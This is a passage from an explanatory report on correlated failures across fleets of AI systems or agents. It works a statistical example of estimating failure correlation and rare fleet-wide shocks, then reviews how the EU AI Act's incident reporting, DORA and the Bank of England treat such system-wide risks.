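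An operator can estimate how strongly its units' failures are linked without knowing why. If s is the standard deviation of the number of units that fail each day, the variance formula from the beginning of this report can be turned round to give

r = [s² / (N p (1 − p)) − 1] / (N − 1)

With 1,000 units and a failure rate of 1%, independent failures would give a standard deviation of about 3. Suppose the records show a standard deviation of 12. Then the variance, s², is 144, and dividing it by 9.9, the variance for independent failures, gives 14.5. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 999 gives a correlation of r = 0.014. This small correlation raised the number of spares from 21 to about 85.

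Part of the spread may have a harmless explanation. If more units fail every Monday because Monday is busy, the operator can plan for that and should remove the weekly pattern before estimating how many surprises to expect.

The estimate can't include a shock that has not happened. Suppose this fleet is also exposed to an event that stops 900 units for a day, on average once every ten years. Over the long run, the correlation is about 0.035. In a year with such an event, the operator's estimate jumps to about 0.19. But 90% of years have no such event, and in those years the operator calculates 0.014 again, which makes the fleet look safer than it is.

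Nagaraj and Lee say the main obstacle to using their theory is that an operator may have seen one fleet-wide event or none. They recommend assuming a range of values for the shock and checking how much the conclusions change. They also warn that an operator can't identify the cause of a wide spread in daily totals from the totals alone. A shared shock, a fault that passes between agents and agents that imitate one another can all produce the same totals. To tell them apart, the operator has to change something, for example by stopping half the agents from communicating for a week and comparing the two halves.

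### What the law asks

Most legal duties apply to a single company or product. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities once the Act's rules for such systems apply. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only two days for such a disruption of critical infrastructure.

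The definition depends on the kind of harm, not on how many systems failed. A provider would have to report one death caused by one copy of a model. If a model that schedules patients stopped in 300 hospitals for two hours and nobody was harmed, the provider would probably have nothing to report under this article, although the event would be a valuable warning.

EU financial law comes closer to dealing with fleets. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and others. Firms must report major technology incidents to their supervisor, and the number of clients affected is one of the criteria for deciding whether an incident is major. DORA also requires each firm to keep a register of its contracts for technology services, which is a list of its dependencies.

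Supervisors can combine these registers to see shared dependencies that no single bank can. The European supervisors used the registers as the first step in identifying the suppliers the whole sector depends on, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). On 18 November 2025, the day of the large Cloudflare outage, they published a list of 19. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* reports that the list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data-centre, telecommunications and financial-technology companies. The supervisors now directly assess whether these companies manage their risks well enough, according to JD Supra's *ESAs Publish List of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers*.

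This oversight can cover a language model that a bank rents through one of the listed cloud companies. But it focuses on suppliers' resilience, and a model can stay available while giving every bank the same bad advice. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that the tools for system-wide risk in financial rules in general were designed for human failures and don't cover agents' effects on one another. DORA imposes no duties on hospitals or robotaxi companies.

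Britain had long held that its existing rules were enough for AI in finance. In her June speech, Breeden said that those rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that a person could not realistically approve every action an agent takes. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* also quotes her concern that agents responding alike to the same trigger could make a market more volatile under stress. She described possible gaps in the rules, but the Bank had not yet proposed a specific duty to test for them.
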